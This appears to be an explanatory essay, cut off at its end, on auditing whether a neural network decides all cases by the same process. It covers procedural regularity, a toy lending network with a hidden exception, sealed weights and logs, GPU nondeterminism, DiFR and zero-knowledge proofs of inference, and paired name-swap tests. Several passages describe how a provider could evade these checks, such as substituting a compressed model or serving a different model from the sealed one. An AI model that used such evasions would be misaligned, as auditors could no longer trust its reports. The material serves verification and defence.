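# Verifying that a neural network decides every case by the same process

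## What "the same process for every case" can mean

Lenders, insurers, employers and public agencies use neural networks to score applications, rank candidates and select cases for review. Such an organisation may claim that it puts every case through the same process, and that an outsider can confirm this by looking inside the network. Checking the claim requires some knowledge of law and software security, and a good deal of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the calculations inside a network.

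European courts already ask for something close to this. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on a February 2025 judgment, describes how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The Court held that whoever controls such a system must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data was used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. A firm can describe the procedure only if it knows which one it applied, and with a neural network "procedure" can mean several different things.

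### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. During training, an automatic procedure gradually changes these numbers until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Developers then usually freeze the weights. To decide a case, a computer turns it into a list of numbers and passes them through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. In one common design, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), that function is max(0, s), which leaves a positive total s unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A unit's output on a particular case is its *activation*, and one complete run from input to output is a *forward pass*.

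*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) sets out how, once a network's weights are fixed, each input determines the activation (value) of every hidden unit (a unit between input and output) and whether that unit is on or off, one layer after another. Two applicants can therefore pass through the same network and switch on quite different units. They went through the same process if that means the same weights, but perhaps not if it means the same activations.

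### Three claims in one phrase

The *same program* claim is that the organisation used the same weights, code, prompt template and settings on every case. (When the network is a language model, the prompt template is the fixed text that surrounds each case.) This claim is about files and records, so checking it doesn't require understanding the network.

*Same treatment* means that cases alike in every relevant respect receive the same outcome. It concerns only inputs and outputs. The definition doesn't specify which respects are relevant, a gap legal philosophers know well. *Hart on the role of justice in the concept of law* (2022) attributes to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart the idea that formal justice has two elements: the command to treat like cases alike and different cases differently, and a separate set of criteria for what counts as alike. Without those criteria, the command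 doesn't determine which cases to treat alike, since any two applicants differ in some way.

*Same mechanism* means that the same internal steps, at a stated level of description, produce the output on every case. Evidence for this has to come from the activations, and whether two cases count as sharing a mechanism depends largely on the level of description chosen.

### Procedural regularity, and why it comes first

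Lawyers and computer scientists call a stricter version of the same-program claim *procedural regularity*. *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016; final version 2017), defines it as the condition that an authority makes its decisions under "an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case". Kroll and colleagues had in mind people picked for a tax audit or an airport search, who can read the whole published rule and still wonder whether they were selected under that rule or by an official on a whim.

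Kroll and colleagues argue that before asking anything else about an algorithm, one must be able to determine that it made the decision in question. Otherwise, they write, verifying its properties is "fruitless". Suppose a lender publishes a model and an expert establishes that it ignores the applicant's sex. If nobody can establish that the lender ran that model on Monday's applications, the expert's finding doesn't show how those applications were decided. Kroll repeats the point in a post for the London School of Economics, writing that without this knowledge it is very difficult even to ask whether a system is fair or lawful. The argument is about what to verify first and does not rank procedure above fairness. It also applies to interpretability, because a perfect account of the steps inside a network is of little use to a refused applicant if a different network made the decision.

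The article breaks the condition into four assurances:

- The authority used the same policy for each decision.
- It specified the policy fully, and recorded the choice, before it knew whom the policy would affect.
- Anyone who has the policy and the inputs of a case can reproduce the decision.
- Where the policy needs a random draw, no interested party controls the draw.

Cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can provide much of this assurance even when the policy stays secret. Procedural regularity requires more than running the same program on every case. A lender that ran one frozen network on every application would still fail to provide the second assurance if it had picked that network from twenty candidates after seeing who had applied.

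Kroll and colleagues point out that the source code of a machine-learning system shows the learning method but not the rule learned from the data. A neural network's weights contain that rule, but as a list of numbers that no applicant could read as a rule. A consistently applied rule may also be a bad one, and may even single people out. Their example is a tax-audit score that adds weight for a particular postal code, gender and birth month, a combination that can be narrow enough to pick out one individual. Kroll and colleagues count a procedure designed to disadvantage a specific person as a breach of the baseline, but a record that the same program ran every time would not reveal such a procedure.

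### What the same program leaves open

The same program can treat like cases differently. If it draws a random number for each application, it can approve one person and refuse another with an identical file a minute later. This can also happen without randomness. In a shorter piece on the same work, Kroll and colleagues mention vehicle control computers programmed to detect an emissions test and reconfigure the car to beat it. The same program ran in the laboratory and on the road, but it treated the two situations differently, even though they were alike in the respect that mattered to anyone concerned with air pollution.

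The same program can use different mechanisms for different cases. For example, a program might multiply single digits by looking up the product in a stored table, and multiply longer numbers by long multiplication. It would give the right product every time, so nobody could complain of unequal treatment even though it uses two methods.

Trained networks seem to do something similar. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers, until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. They then tested whether the network, partway through, had added the first two numbers, the last two, or the first and third. Up to layer 4 it held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. In the layers between, each of these three hypotheses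 passed some tests and failed others. They inferred that the network represents different quantities for different inputs. The inference is reasonable, but the results don't require it. They themselves ask whether a description that passes 70% of its tests is mostly right or completely misleading.

Equal outputs are also weak evidence that the mechanism is the same. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained thirty small recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All thirty reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activations of chosen units with the values those units take on another input, and looked for the smallest group of units that switched the network's answer to the one for that other input in more than 90% of trials. Ten networks needed two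 units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. An auditor usually worries about differences between cases inside one network, and these are differences between networks, but they show that perfect accuracy does not determine how a network reaches its answers.

Outcomes affect people directly, but mechanism matters too, mainly because of the cases nobody has checked. An auditor who has reviewed five hundred loan decisions would like to conclude something about the other fifty thousand, and Kroll and colleagues observe that generalising from particular inputs and outputs requires knowing the program's internal structure. If an analyst can establish that a program behaves identically over a whole class of inputs, one test shows how it treats them all. Outside testing alone also doesn't establish why two similar applications get very different answers. Kroll and colleagues list three possible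 causes: somebody wrote special-case logic for one of them, the two fall naturally into different categories, or the rule reacts sharply to small changes in its input.

### A toy lending network

A network with three hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are an applicant's income x, debt y (in the same unit) and a code z from 0 to 10. The hidden units are

h1 = max(0, x − y)

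h2 = max(0, y − x)

h3 = max(0, z − 9)

and the output is

score = h1 − 2·h2 + 10·h3.

The lender approves any application that scores at least 1. Three applicants, written as (x, y, z), fare as follows.

| Applicant | h1 | h2 | h3 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | approve |
| (2, 5, 3) | 0 | 3 | 0 | −6 | refuse |
| (2, 5, 10) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | approve |

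The lender used the same weights for all three cases, so it can truthfully claim that it used the same program. The last two applicants have identical incomes and debts but got opposite outcomes. Whether the lender treated like cases alike depends on what z stands for. If code 10 means that a relative has guaranteed the loan, the two cases differ in a way most people would accept as relevant. If z is the number of the branch that took the application, most people would not accept the difference as relevant, and one branch has been approving applicants whom the other ten would refuse.

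At every code up to 9, the unit h3 stays at zero, and the network approves exactly those applicants whose income exceeds their debt by at least 1. At code 10, h3 adds ten points, so the network approves anyone whose debt exceeds their income by no more than 4.5. This is a *hidden exception*, a rare kind of input on which the network decides by a different mechanism than usual. A sample of past decisions with no code 10 will not reveal it.

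### One rule or two?

The exception looks like a second mechanism. It is less clear whether h1 and h2 count as one mechanism or two, since the applicants (5, 2, 3) and (2, 5, 3) also got their scores through different units.

There is a reasonable argument that the network uses two rules. According to *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019), a ReLU network reduces to a single linear model, a weighted sum of the inputs, once the pattern of active units is fixed. That sum is x − y for (5, 2, 3) and 2x − 2y for (2, 5, 3). An extra unit of income raises the first applicant's score by 1 and the second's by 2, so the two applicants face different formulas.

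However, counting patterns of active units easily overstates the number of different processes. Changing the weight on h2 from −2 to −1 makes the score h1 − h2, which equals x − y whichever is larger. Different units are still active for the two applicants, but the formula is now the same. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that this can also happen in larger networks. If some inputs zero out a whole layer, neighbouring regions with different activation patterns can share one linear function. A network with a hundred hidden units also has 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable on/off combinations. Many of them can never occur, but an auditor who counted each as a separate rule would still find a new "process" for almost every applicant.

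Alternatively, we can ask what the units do together. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares a network with a *high-level model*, a short, readable algorithm proposed as a description of what the network computes. Roughly, the network implements the algorithm if values inside the network can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that changing a value in the network has the effect the algorithm predicts. One of the paper's examples includes the pair discussed here, max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a). The paper treats the two units as one variable that represents whether a and b are equal.

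The toy network can be treated the same way. If the high-level model is "subtract debt from income and approve if the difference is at least 1", h1 and h2 can jointly stand for the difference. Copying both values from (5, 2, 3) into the forward pass for (2, 5, 3) changes the score to 3 and approves the refused applicant, as the model predicts for a difference of 3. Copying only h1 leaves both units at 3, a state no real applicant can produce, and gives a score of −3. The two units therefore behave as one quantity only when taken together. The lender could delete h2 without changing any decision at codes 0 to 9, because an applicant with more debt than income would then score 0, which is below the threshold of 1.

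So h1 and h2 are one rule if the description is about decisions and the difference between income and debt, but two if it is about how many points each unit of income earns. The points would matter to a lender that used the score to set an interest rate. Neither answer is more correct until someone states what the claim covers.

### Level of description and range of inputs

A lender caught with the exception at code 10 could try to exploit this freedom by writing, "Approve if income exceeds debt by at least 1, or if the code is 10 and debt exceeds income by no more than 4.5." That sentence is exact for whole-number codes. It is also grammatically one rule, and the lender applied it to everyone.

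Any network can be described as following a single rule if the rule may branch on the input. Pîslar and colleagues formalise this as a combined model, which divides the possible inputs into groups and assigns a different algorithm to each. They use combined models to describe a network more accurately than one simple algorithm could. In a second experiment, GPT-2 small evaluated 64 true-or-false expressions. When every test had to succeed, no single candidate algorithm covered more than about half the inputs, while one combination of two covered 88%. But the definition doesn't limit the number of branches, so a combined model could have one for every possible input. It would then be a lookup table, which can fit any network.

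Making a description vaguer is just as easy. Pîslar and colleagues also consider a *trivial model*, which goes straight from the inputs to the complete answer with no intermediate steps. It passed every test at every layer of their adding network but explained nothing about what happens inside. They therefore score a hypothesis on how faithfully it matches the network and on what share of the inputs it covers with some actual internal structure. Raising one score tends to lower the other.

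Geiger and colleagues discuss a more radical result, a 2025 theorem by Sutter and co-workers. If we allow any translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, then under fairly mild conditions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. These translations are so convoluted that Sutter's group struggled to find them, even knowing they existed. Geiger and colleagues still accept a permissive notion of implementation, but they say a claim that a network implements an algorithm can be true without explaining much. They think a good explanation should be compact and predict what the system will do on untried inputs.

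A compact description can mislead an auditor, though. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input. Strictly speaking, the network implements the algorithm with that exception included. They allow that the simpler version may sometimes explain more, for instance if the surrounding system tends to correct the odd response as an error. A cognitive scientist may accept the simpler version, but someone auditing a lender cannot, because the odd response may be a favour to one branch's customers.

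To be testable, a claim of one mechanism must therefore state its level and range. For the toy network, a testable version would be "For every applicant with a code from 0 to 9, the network computes the difference between income and debt in h1 and h2, and approves when that difference is at least 1." This claim is true, but extending the range to 10 would make it false, because the applicant (2, 5, 10) is a counterexample.

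## Showing that the same model made every decision

The claim about codes 0 to 9 is about one set of weights. To apply it to last year's loans, an auditor first needs evidence that the lender used those weights, with the same settings, for every loan. The evidence is sealed files, records and repeated calculations.

### A lottery that applicants could check

Kroll and colleagues demonstrate their approach on a much simpler program, the US State Department's diversity visa lottery, which randomly picks people who may apply for an immigrant visa. Publishing the program would not be enough here either, because an official could rerun it until a friend won.

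The available tools include commitments, methods for fair random choices, and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment usually relies on a *hash function*, a formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one character of the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. An organisation can publish the string today and keep the file secret. If it shows the file to an auditor next year, the auditor can recompute the string and compare it with the published one.

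A simplified lottery with 1,000 applicants and one visa shows how to combine commitments with a fair random choice. Before the draw, the department publishes commitments to its program, to the list of applicants (numbered 000 to 999) and to a secret number, say 417. It attaches a long random string to the secret number before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could find the number by hashing all thousand possibilities. Each applicant gets a receipt with their number. Someone outside the department then rolls three ten-sided dice in public and gets 862. The department reveals 417, and the program adds the two numbers and keeps the last three digits. The total is 1,279, so applicant 279 wins.

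The department chose 417 before anyone rolled the dice, and the person rolling them didn't know the number, so neither could control the result alone. Anyone can check the addition. The department also can't secretly drop an applicant after the draw, because the list would no longer match its commitment.

### Sealing the program and logging the cases

An organisation that uses a neural network can follow the same procedure, but its program has more parts, and the first step is to list them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for checking a provider's calculations, includes in a full specification the network's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings, and the *seed*, the starting number from which a computer generates its random numbers. A lender that uses a language model would have to add the prompt template, the documents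 the system retrieves, the tools the model can call (a credit-bureau lookup, for example) and the version of the software that runs the system.

It is easy to miss part of a model's input when recording it. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the prompt template of Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta, normally inserts the date. When their tests ran past midnight, the model received a different prompt on the second day. This alone produced differences of up to 37.6% between machines that would otherwise have agreed, and they had to hold the date constant before they could measure anything else. A lender whose template inserts the date would have the same trouble reproducing a decision on a later day if it had logged only the application form.

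The second step is to commit to the whole bundle before deciding the first case. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which a financial institution must show that its credit-risk scores come from an approved model, without revealing the model. The commitment covers the weights, the calibration data and the tables used in the calculation, and changing a single parameter invalidates it. A routine model update therefore needs a new commitment, and an auditor reviewing a year with one update has two programs to examine.

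For each case, the organisation should log the exact input with the template filled in, the retrieved text, the results of any tool calls, the seed, the commitment in force at the time, and the output, in addition to any records the law requires. It has to store the tool results themselves because the credit bureau may give a different answer by the time of the audit.

Commercial services cover only part of this. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered as of September 2026. All four had some way to track retrieved documents, but none protected those records cryptographically against tampering. Two signed parts of a model's reasoning or its tool calls. An organisation can protect its own log by including each entry's hash in the next entry and regularly publishing the latest hash. Deleting the entry for case 212 would then break the chain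 from case 213 onwards.

Finally, after the organisation has sealed the log, the auditor picks cases at random, checks the weights against the commitment, reruns the cases and compares the outputs. The comparison also catches honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a software bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the company's models from choosing their most likely next words. A commitment to the weights would not have revealed the bug, because it was in the software around them.

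The size of the sample determines what the auditor can rule out. Suppose the lender used a different model on one application in a thousand, and that re-running such a case always exposes the switch. A random sample of 500 cases has a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and the auditor would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance. Sampling quickly exposes a lender that switched models for everybody, but it will probably miss a switch made for one applicant.

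### Why an honest re-run can differ

The lottery program adds whole numbers, so an auditor can insist on an exact match. A lender that uses a neural network could fail that test even if it did nothing wrong.

The simplest reason a rerun can give a different output is randomness. A language model gives every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) a score and usually draws one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly chance affects the draw. An auditor can repeat the draw with the logged seed, or the lender can avoid random draws by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

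Even at temperature zero, outputs can change because computers round numbers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Just above 1, the next number that bfloat16 can represent is 1.0078125, and the computer rounds everything between to the nearer of the two. The order of addition then matters:

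(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078125

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027: the first sum, 1.0016, rounds to 1, and 1 + 0.0027 = 1.0027 also rounds to 1

A lender that approved scores above 1.005 would approve this applicant in the first order and refuse in the second.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the order of addition changes because a server groups requests that arrive together into a *batch*, and the routines on its graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers differently depending on the batch's size. With few requests, a routine may split a long sum into parts, work on them at the same time and add the partial totals, while with many it may keep a single running total. The server can therefore round the same applicant's numbers differently depending on how busy it is. The routines also differ between GPU models.

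In most networks, the other requests in the batch affect only the rounding. *Mixture-of-experts* models can be an exception. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that experts can have limited capacity, so the choice of experts for one token may depend on what else the server is processing. One applicant's data could then pass through different weights because of who else applied at the same time. The lender would still be running the same program, but an auditor might need to know the rest of the batch to replay the case exactly.

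### How large the differences are, and what it costs to remove them

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four language models at temperature zero in twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The largest variation came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition with thirty problems, they report that its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve configurations, or just under three problems. The standard deviation of its answer length was about 9,000 tokens.

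Other models and tests gave much steadier results. Two models that don't write long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same competition, and all four models varied by less than 2 points on a larger set of mathematics problems. Rounding has more chances to change a long answer. At one point, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration, but in another configuration "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once two runs choose different words, everything after that can differ. A network that produces a single credit score doesn't write a sequence of words, so I expect rounding to change only decisions close to the cut-off, although Yuan and colleagues did not test such networks.

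One remedy is more precise arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on AIME'24 fell to zero or nearly zero for all four models. Another is *batch-invariant kernels*, GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These make the calculation repeatable on a given type of GPU, but they are slower. Cooper and colleagues cite a report that an early set from Thinking Machines Lab slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%. Gond and colleagues tested that company's routines on one matrix shape from an 8-billion-parameter model and found them 63% slower than the GPU maker's own. In a test with eleven simultaneous requests, one of which needed a repeatable answer, switching the whole batch to the slower routines cut output by 56%.

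Other methods get the same result with less overhead. Gond and colleagues let the server produce tokens at full speed, then recalculate them in blocks of fixed size. If the recalculated tokens differ, the server goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction. To remove differences between GPU types, Cooper and colleagues fix the order of every addition in a network's matrix multiplications. Their routines gave bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU in all seven test cases. The team did not rewrite the rest of the network, which could still behave differently on different chips.

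Slower arithmetic matters a great deal to a company that serves millions of chat users. A lender that decides a few thousand applications a day can probably accept it, and exact replay would make the lender's audit much simpler.

### Comparing outputs when exact equality fails

When a provider can't or won't make its calculations exactly repeatable, the auditor has to decide whether a difference is small enough to be a rounding error. The main method in *DiFR*, called Token-DiFR, does this by fixing the randomness. Its sampling procedure uses the seed to generate a random number for each possible token, multiplies that number by the temperature, adds it to the model's score for the token, and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor who has the weights and the seed can recalculate these totals and measure how far the logged token's total falls below the highest one.

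Suppose the auditor's totals are 2.31 for "refuse" and 2.30 for "approve", and the lender's log shows "approve". A slight difference in rounding could explain the gap of 0.01. If the log instead showed a token with a total of −4, the gap would be 6.31, and the auditor would suspect that the lender had used a different model or seed. If rounding does explain the first case, the lender has told the truth about its program, but the applicant got the loan because of a rounding error. An auditor should therefore report near-ties even when the replay counts as a success.

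A single token is rarely enough evidence, so Karvonen and colleagues average the gaps over many tokens. They compare this average with those from trusted machines running the agreed program, which show how much difference to expect from rounding alone. In tests on three open models with between 8 and 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest.

They then tried to detect several kinds of cheating or error, such as replacing the weights with a compressed 4-bit copy, which is cheaper to run. Token-DiFR detected this within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.) Detecting compression of only the intermediate values that the model stores while writing was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

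The method had more trouble with the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. When the auditor accepted several types of hardware as honest, the average gap did not reliably reveal a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It became reliable within a few thousand tokens when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider. Giving more weight to rare large gaps also helped.

The main limitation for someone auditing decisions is that thousands of tokens usually come from many cases. Karvonen and colleagues state that at these sizes the test verifies the batch as a whole. If a lender's model answers only "approve" or "refuse", 3,000 tokens come from roughly 3,000 applicants, and a good average is weak evidence about any one of them.

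A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs far less output. As the network decides a case, the provider saves a compressed *fingerprint* of its activations. The auditor later recalculates the fingerprint and compares the two. This method detected the 4-bit copy from two tokens. But a provider could make up an answer, run the correct model on it and save a valid fingerprint, so the auditor also needs Token-DiFR to check that the model chose that answer.

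Both methods require the auditor to have the weights, so they work when the model is open, when a provider is checking its own servers, or when the auditor is under a confidentiality agreement. A refused applicant would have to rely on such an auditor.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the visa lottery, the department could use one to show a losing applicant that it had followed the sealed program, while keeping other people's personal details private. For a neural network, the statement is that *inference*, which means running the trained network on an input, produces a particular output when done with the sealed weights on a particular input.

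In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the provider is the prover and has the weights, the input and every activation. It publishes a commitment to the weights. The auditor has that commitment, the output, the proof, and either the input or a commitment to it. For each layer, the provider separately proves that the output follows from the layer's input and the committed weights. A chain of hashes links each layer to the next. The auditor accepts only if every proof passes and every link matches.

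An accepted proof shows that the output is correct for those weights and that input. A provider that used a cheaper model could pass only by breaking the cryptography or by luck. For a 32-layer network, Wang puts the chance of accepting a false result at about 3 in 10³⁷ under standard assumptions. Unlike the statistical tests, such a proof covers an individual case. It hides the weights and activations from the auditor, but the provider still sees the applicant's data.

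These proofs use whole-number arithmetic, which has no rounding that depends on the order of operations. The developer first has to convert the network into that form, and Scaramuzza and colleagues caution that the proof then covers the converted network rather than the original. They cite conversion errors of up to one part in a thousand. With a cut-off of 1, an applicant who scores 1.0005 on the original network could fall below the cut-off on the converted one. The lender can avoid this mismatch by using the converted network for its real decisions too.

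The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra work at typically 1,000 times the original calculation or more. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025; not the Wang of *NanoZK*) adapted the method to DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, but timed only some of its components. The table gives reported times for networks of different sizes. These were measured on different machines, so only large differences are meaningful.

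| Source | Network | What the time covers | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | credit-risk network, 7,800 parameters | one full decision | 0.74 seconds |
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | one full decision | about 8 seconds |
| Wang, *NanoZK* | one block of a small language model (width 128) | the full block | 94 seconds |
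| Wang, *NanoZK* | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | one forward pass, projected | about 14 minutes |
| Anchuri and colleagues, citing a 2024 system | language model, up to 13 billion parameters | one inference | about 15 minutes |
| Wang, DeepSeek-V3 | language model, 671 billion parameters | one matrix multiplication | about 57 hours |

Checking a proof is much faster. The credit-risk proof took 0.15 seconds to verify, and the 57-hour one about a third of a second.

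A bank with a small scoring network could already prove individual decisions, because an extra second's wait is acceptable for a loan. Proofs take much longer for language models that reason before they answer, because these models need a forward pass for every token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. In Ansari's review, none of the four providers offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference. Ansari rated the technique "Requires R&D", a category for mechanisms roughly five to ten years away, and concluded that producing proofs took too much computation for use with the largest models.

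Checking only part of the calculation is faster. In the protocol by Anchuri and colleagues, the provider commits to every activation in a forward pass. The verifier picks an output unit at random and checks that its value follows from the units feeding into it and the correct weights. It then picks one of those units and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. This takes the provider milliseconds. The protocol reveals some of the network's values, so it is not zero-knowledge. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it is designed to detect a substitute model that behaves substantially differently from the agreed one. The guarantee would not cover a copy that differed only for applicants with code 10.

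Some chips can also help by running a program in an isolated area and signing a statement of which code they loaded there, which is called *attestation*. Ansari considered this closer to practical use than zero-knowledge proofs, perhaps two to three years away for AI services. Attestation requires the auditor to trust the chip's maker.

### The limits of this evidence

A lender could seal one model, use it to prove a few decisions whenever an auditor asks, and use another model for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. They suggest closing it by attesting the running service or by linking every input and output it handles to the commitment. Receipts like those in the lottery would add another check, since an applicant could compare the decision in their letter with the one in the log. A commitment shows that the weights have stayed the same since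 the organisation sealed them, but it does not show that they are the model the organisation advertised.

Even with those gaps closed, the evidence shows which program ran but not how that program decides. The lender with the three-unit network could seal its weights, log every application and pass all of these tests without the auditor learning of the exception at code 10.

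## Testing from outside whether like cases are treated alike

An auditor who can submit applications and read the decisions can test whether like cases are treated alike without seeing the network's weights. The usual method is to submit two applications that differ only in one respect that should not matter, and compare the decisions.

Whether a test reveals unequal treatment depends on which change the auditor tries. In the three-unit lending network, where z is the branch number, the refused applicant (2, 5, 3) gets the loan if the auditor changes the branch to 10. Because this network always gives the same output for the same input, that one pair proves that the branch number changed the decision. But an auditor who tried one other branch at random would have only a one-in-ten chance of picking branch 10.

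Auditors can vary more when they test a language model, because it reads text. They swap the applicant's name for one more common in another ethnic group, reverse the order of the options in the prompt, or reword a letter without changing its facts. Names can suggest social class as well as race, so if a name swap changes the decision, it doesn't show which of them mattered. One safeguard is a placebo test, which swaps two names from the same group. If these swaps change the decision just as often, the model is probably reacting to names in general.

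### Forty flips in a thousand pairs

Suppose an auditor submits each of 1,000 loan applications twice, once under a name associated with group A and once under a name associated with group B. The two decisions agree in 960 pairs. In 30 pairs the model approves only the A version, and in 10 it approves only the B version.

If the names made no difference, each of the 40 flips would be equally likely to favour either group. We would expect 20 to favour A, with a standard deviation of √(40 × ½ × ½), or about 3.2. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, is about 0.002. This is McNemar's test. The approval rates differ by (30 − 10)/1,000, or 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 3.2 points.

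If the flips had split 20 to 20, the gap would be zero, with an interval of about 1.2 points either way, but 4% of applicants would still have got a different answer under the other name. The model's decisions may vary from run to run, or the change of name may help some applicants and hurt as many others. To find out, the auditor can submit the same 1,000 applications twice without changing anything. If about 40 decisions differ, run-to-run variation is enough to explain the flips. If only five differ, the names probably matter even though neither group is favoured overall. Run-to-run variation is a poor explanation for a 30–10 split, because it would not tend to favour either group.

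The 30–10 result supports a claim only about these names, this prompt, and applications like these. It doesn't identify which of the 30 applicants were approved because of the name. Even if no decisions flipped in 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, the true flip rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 150 people in 50,000.

### Repeating and rewording

Before attributing differences in a language model's answers to anything else, an auditor needs to measure how often rounding and random draws change its answer to an identical request. The rate varies a good deal. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that agreement never fell below 95.54% across five runs of twelve models judging other models' answers at temperature zero. In a small check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Luna repeated its earlier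 verdict on only 71 of 82 items.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of models that label legal contracts, shows why this baseline matters. When the researchers changed the amount or order of the output they requested, a model called Jev changed 4 of 90 labels in each comparison. It also changed 4 of 90 when they repeated the same request. Without the repeats, they might have concluded that the format had affected the labels.

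Repeating a request and rewording it test different kinds of consistency. According to *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a model can become more consistent across repetitions while becoming less consistent across rewordings. Consistent answers can also be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate.

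Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested whether rewording a complaint changes the decision, using 1,000 complaints that US consumers had made about financial firms. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, meant to suggest writers who differed in age, place, education and social status. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

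Older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but the rate of money awards never differed by more than 0.5 percentage points between groups. Decisions on individual complaints were less consistent. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money in 3.8% of pairs with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% with GPT-5-mini. These rates are high given how rarely the models awarded money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it to 8.6% of versions, so if one version got money, the chance that another version of the same complaint got none was about 22% (half of 3.8%, divided by 8.6%).

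Most of this variation came from incidental wording rather than the age or education the style suggested. Jev's probabilities changed by an average of 0.021 when Priest resubmitted the same text, 0.091 between two rewrites in the same style, and 0.092 between rewrites in different styles.

The rewrites may have changed the facts, so Priest had two other language models compare a sample of them with the originals. One model flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites and the other in 11.7%, and they seldom flagged the same ones. In that sample, GPT-4o-mini gave different decisions about money in 5.0% of all pairs and in 4.7% of pairs that passed the check. The flagged changes therefore explain few of the differing decisions, though undetected changes may explain some of the rest.

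### Changing a fact that should matter

A model that refused everybody would pass every test described so far, so an auditor also has to vary the relevant facts and see whether the decisions change.

In the lending network, the auditor can take an applicant with a debt of 5 and raise the income one unit at a time. The network starts approving the applicant at an income of 6 at branch 3, and at an income of 1 at branch 10. The auditor learns from this that the branch changes the cut-off, and roughly by how much, without looking inside the network.

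Priest ran a similar test on 200 complaints. One edit added a documented bank error that had cost the customer money, and another recast the problem as the customer's own mistake or something the customer had agreed to. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often after the first edit. Across the three systems, the effect of changing the facts was 49 to 387 times as large as the largest difference between groups of styles, so insensitivity to the complaints' content can't explain the small gaps between groups.

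### Hiring and lending

An audit also has to use the same prompt as the organisation. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés under names that signalled different races and genders, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt warned against discrimination. When the prompts gave little other context, the four open models' interview rates differed by race by about 2 percentage points or less.

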